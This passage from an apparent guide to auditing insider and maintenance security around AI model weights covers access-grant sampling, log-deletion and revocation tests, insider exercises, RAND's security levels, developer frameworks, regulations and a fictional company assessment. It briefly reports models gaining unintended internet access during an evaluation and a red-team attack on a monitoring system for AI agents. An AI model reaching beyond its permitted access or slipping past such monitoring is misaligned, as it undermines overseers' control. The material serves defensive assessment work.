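| Run an authorized insider exercise | Controls stop the tester, or staff notice in time to prevent the harm | The tester reaches the target and nobody notices |

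### Starting from the right list

The assessor should choose which access grants to check, because a manager might pick tidy ones. For each grant, she compares the fault report, the approval, the commands the engineer ran and the time the access ended. Suppose she checks 60 random grants from the 1,920 in the earlier example. If 5% are improper, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are improper, the chance falls to 45%, so it makes sense to check all 96 grants that involved the weights.

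A sample of grants can only contain access that went through the approval system, so she also picks logins from the servers' own records and looks for the grant behind each one. A missing fault number on an otherwise sound grant is probably a clerical error, but a login with no grant is much more serious because it means somebody has a way around the control.

To check whether any drives have gone missing, the assessor should take twenty serial numbers from installation records a few years old and ask where each drive is now. If she samples from the list of destroyed drives instead, she will never pick one that disappeared.

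### Trying things that shouldn't work

For the refusal test, a cooperating engineer asks to read a dummy weight file and gives a reason that doesn't fit his job. One refusal is weak evidence that the control works. Approvers who catch only 60% of bad requests would probably refuse one request, but they would refuse five in a row only about 8% of the time. The test should therefore use five requests, sent to different approvers on different days.

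Software-enforced limits work the same way every time until somebody changes them, so automatic tests suit them better. In February 2026 Anthropic described running such tests on new infrastructure code where appropriate, for example to confirm that two machines that shouldn't exchange network traffic still can't.

A similar test would be to try opening an outside web page from a machine that should have no internet access. Anthropic seems not to have done this often enough. As thezvi pointed out, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and the company noticed only after a large retrospective review.

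To test the log, the assessor creates a clearly marked entry, waits for it to reach the outside copy, and asks an administrator to delete the original. She should also pause logging on a test server for ten minutes, because a system that detects deleted entries may not detect that logging has stopped.

### Timing a revocation

The assessor tests how quickly a departing contractor loses access. She creates an account for an imaginary contractor with the usual access, opens a session, and has the vendor report that the contractor has left. She then keeps trying every way into the system, including the open session, until none of them works. The result is the time it took to close the last one, because an average would hide a login that still worked after the others had been closed. Opexus promptly cut off one of the Akhter twins, but the other still had access and deleted the databases.

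Response time should be counted from when the person leaves, even if the vendor takes a day to report it. Anthropic's 90-minute response to the stolen key would be a reasonable target for the security team, but it excludes the weeks before the company knew about the theft.

### The insider exercise

In an insider exercise, a tester gets the access that normally comes with one job and tries to reach something valuable, such as a dummy copy of the weights. A few senior people know about it, but the staff who handle alarms don't. The exercise should test controls rather than tempt employees with fake bribes, because such bribes would damage trust and reveal little about the system.

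Developers have planned or run exercises of roughly this kind. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included simulated insider attacks and decoy files that look like model weights (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alarm on one is rarely false. The plans were not binding, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published results. It has allowed at least one outside attack on its system for monitoring AI agents. ai.rud.is reported that a METR staff member spent three weeks on this in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

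The defences may still have worked even if a tester reaches the decoy, so the assessor has to compare the time staff took to notice with the time the harm would take. If staff notice after two days, that is well in time with the egress limit from the earlier example, but without the limit the copying would have finished on the first night.

An exercise that finds nothing may have been too short or too narrow. Exercises should cover staff in several jobs over time, including support agents and technicians, because a company that tests only its engineers learns nothing about the vendor's staff.

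### RAND's five levels

Test results show whether particular controls work, but not which attackers the whole system could withstand. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights offers a scale for that. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get at the weights, and sets out five security levels, each aimed at a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
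| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

RAND generally included an attack vector only if there was evidence of its use in a real attack. It also accepted newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. Some of the included vectors need no hacking, such as bribing an employee or getting an accomplice hired.

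RAND then asked experts how feasible each vector would be for each class of attacker, and roughly averaged their answers. It interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats, and most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and an assessor shouldn't treat them as measurements.

RAND advises developers to run a dedicated insider threat programme and to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights. Using the figures from the earlier inventory, if one person in 1,000 would steal the weights given the chance, a group of 340 has about a 29% chance of containing at least one thief, while a group of 60 has about a 6% chance. The smaller group lowers the risk this much only if the other 280 people really can't copy the weights.

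RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach level 5. The most capable states can combine hacking, recruited staff and equipment altered before delivery. Stopping all of that would require very strong isolation, more work on secure hardware, and probably help from governments. Isolation is especially difficult for a commercial service because the model has to answer requests over the internet almost all the time.

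Anthropic has since tried some of this on a small scale. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they slow work, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. But it had not focused on the corresponding physical controls, so the prototypes offer little evidence about technicians. In October it also added data-centre physical security to its goals.

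### Knowledge that fits in someone's head

Stealing weights requires moving large files, but staff can memorize other secrets. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapt the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They identify 44 attack vectors and point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this knowledge.

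An egress limit is useless against that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main remedy, so that each person sees only the part of a project they need. At level 3, a company also formally classifies information and adds controls on insider risk. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some measures might take years to prepare.

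Most servicing staff don't need such restrictions, because they don't need to see the research. A technician who repairs a network switch in a research area may walk past a dozen screens and a whiteboard. An assessor can take the same walk and write down what she can read. If she learns how the next model works, the company should clear the room before repairs or move the equipment.

### What developers claim

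*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of companies' internal models, puts the leading AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. This is one commentator's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February 2026 report. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, but the report excluded sophisticated insiders, the people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

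The August report kept that exclusion, and no later public document appears to have changed it. ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the report's ten security controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. The report also predicted that protection would get harder as the company adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by July 2027, but its public goals don't include bringing sophisticated insiders into scope.

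Outside review fills little of this gap. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from that review. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the models it covers could automate AI research and the public version leaves out a lot. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request an outside review of a risk report. thezvi noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time.

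OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists safeguards but doesn't identify which insiders they should stop. OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and restricts outgoing data by default when models run.

OpenAI says in its framework that granting access to unreleased models' parameters "may be monitored and logged", so an assessor should ask whether it always is. The framework also cites outside penetration tests and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an auditor checks how controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit is useful evidence, but only for the systems and controls in its scope. OpenAI doesn't define which insiders it covers, so the lack of a stated exclusion is no reason to think it is better protected than Anthropic.

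Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, from level 2 up to level 4, which applies to models that could automate AI research. These levels are targets and don't show how controls performed in testing. Level 2 on RAND's scale doesn't require protection against insiders, even if the people who service the model could do a lot of harm.

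### What the rules require

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes AI companies' own policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. That helps explain why these laws mostly require developers to describe their security measures and then follow them, and largely let developers choose the controls.

| Rule | What it requires on insiders or maintenance | Status in early December 2026 |
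|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A security goal that covers insider threats; background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights | Voluntary; the AI Act duties it supports have applied since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, including by people inside the company | In force since 1 January 2026 |
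| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar duties to California's | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Detailed controls on maintenance and the people who do it | Required for US federal systems; voluntary for most private companies |

"Unreleased" weights in these rules are best read as weights the developer has not made public. A model can serve millions of customers a day while its weights are unreleased, so the rules matter for deployed systems as well as for models in development.

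The security part of the EU code applies to the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs the code can replace the listed safeguards with others that achieve the same goal. A company that doesn't sign must still show adequate security under the AI Act. OpenAI uses one document as both its Californian framework and its public summary for the EU code, so an assessor who sees the same promise under both laws should count it once.

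Reporting duties differ more between the EU and California than the safeguards do. Under the EU code, developers should make a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including theft of weights. California requires developers to report unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An engineer could copy and sell a model without triggering the California duty, unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

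Most of the detail on servicing comes from the maintenance section of NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls that the US standards agency wrote without AI in mind. It tells organizations to approve and monitor all maintenance, on site or remote, and to keep a list of authorized maintenance staff. Anyone without the required access authorization has to work under a supervisor who has it and who has the technical skill to follow the work. Microsoft's digital escorts often had the authorization but lacked the technical skill.

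The same section requires staff to erase data from equipment before it leaves for repair, and to close remote connections when the work ends. After maintenance, somebody must also check that any security controls the work might have affected still function. For an AI system, these controls would include the classifiers, the egress limit and the log. A private developer can write these requirements into contracts with its cloud provider and vendors, then test that they are met.

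### A worked assessment

Fernhill is a fictional company with 90 employees that sells a bookkeeping agent. It runs the agent on 12 rented cloud servers. The agent uses a model that Fernhill fine-tuned, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. A support vendor supplies 35 people to answer customers' questions. Fernhill's security policy is well written and covers every safeguard discussed so far.

An assessor spends two weeks there and gets these results:

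| Test | Result at Fernhill |
|---|---|
| 60 access grants and 60 server logins | All the grants match a job; four logins have no grant and used a shared emergency password |
| Five improper requests | Approvers refuse four; one approves a support agent's request to read all of a customer's conversations |
| Deleting a test log entry | The deletion works and nobody gets an alarm; the only other copy is in the same cloud account |
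| Tracing ten retired drives | The provider supplies an outside audit report but no records of individual drives |
| Revoking a vendor login | The vendor takes 26 hours to report the departure; an open session lasts eight hours after that |
| Exercise as a support agent | The tester finds working agent credentials for 200 customers in a support tool; no alarm |

All 60 grants at Fernhill passed, to the manager's relief, but the assessor is less sure of the result because an administrator could have deleted the records that would have shown a problem. The failed log test weakens every pass that depends on the same log. It also means nobody can rule out earlier misuse of the credentials.

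She ranks the repairs by how much harm each weakness allows, how many people could cause it, and how soon Fernhill can fix it:

1. Remove the agent credentials from the support tool and replace all of them. Any of the 35 support agents could use them to act as a customer. Hiding the old credentials isn't enough, because somebody may already have copied them. This should take about two days.
2. Make vendor logins expire at the end of each shift and close open sessions at the same time. If 14 support agents leave in a year and each keeps access for 34 hours, former staff have 476 hours of access a year. With eight-hour shifts, the most they could have is 112 hours, even if the vendor reports every departure late.
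3. Replace the shared emergency password with a separate emergency login for each engineer, and send an alert whenever somebody uses one. At present, anyone who knows the password can reach the servers, and the log doesn't show who did.
4. Send the logs to an account that Fernhill's administrators can't change. This doesn't stop anyone from doing harm, so it ranks below the first three repairs. But it takes half a day, so Fernhill should do it on the first afternoon, before the other changes create records worth keeping.
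5. Limit support agents to the one conversation a customer has chosen to share. The approver who let the bad request through may need training, but with a narrower tool there would be far fewer requests to judge.
6. Encrypt the servers' drives with a key that Fernhill controls, and ask the provider which of its staff could read a running server's memory. The provider's operators could do serious harm, but its outside audit offers some assurance, and they have less to gain from a small company's model than a support agent has from 200 customers' accounts.

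The list has no egress limit because one wouldn't protect the most valuable thing that Fernhill's support staff can reach, the credentials, which fit in a text message. A limit would slow down copying of the weights, from about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second to 13 days at 1 megabit per second, so the assessor suggests adding one after the six repairs.

If Fernhill's model were among the most capable in the world, its weights would be worth far more than its customers' accounts, and the egress limit and the questions for the cloud provider would move to the top of the ranking.

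Three weeks later, Fernhill reports that it has finished the first four repairs. The assessor asks for a new support login and tries one of the old credentials, which no longer works. She then deletes another test entry from the log. This time the system sends an alert after four minutes, but it goes to a shared mailbox that nobody reads at night, so she leaves the fourth repair open.
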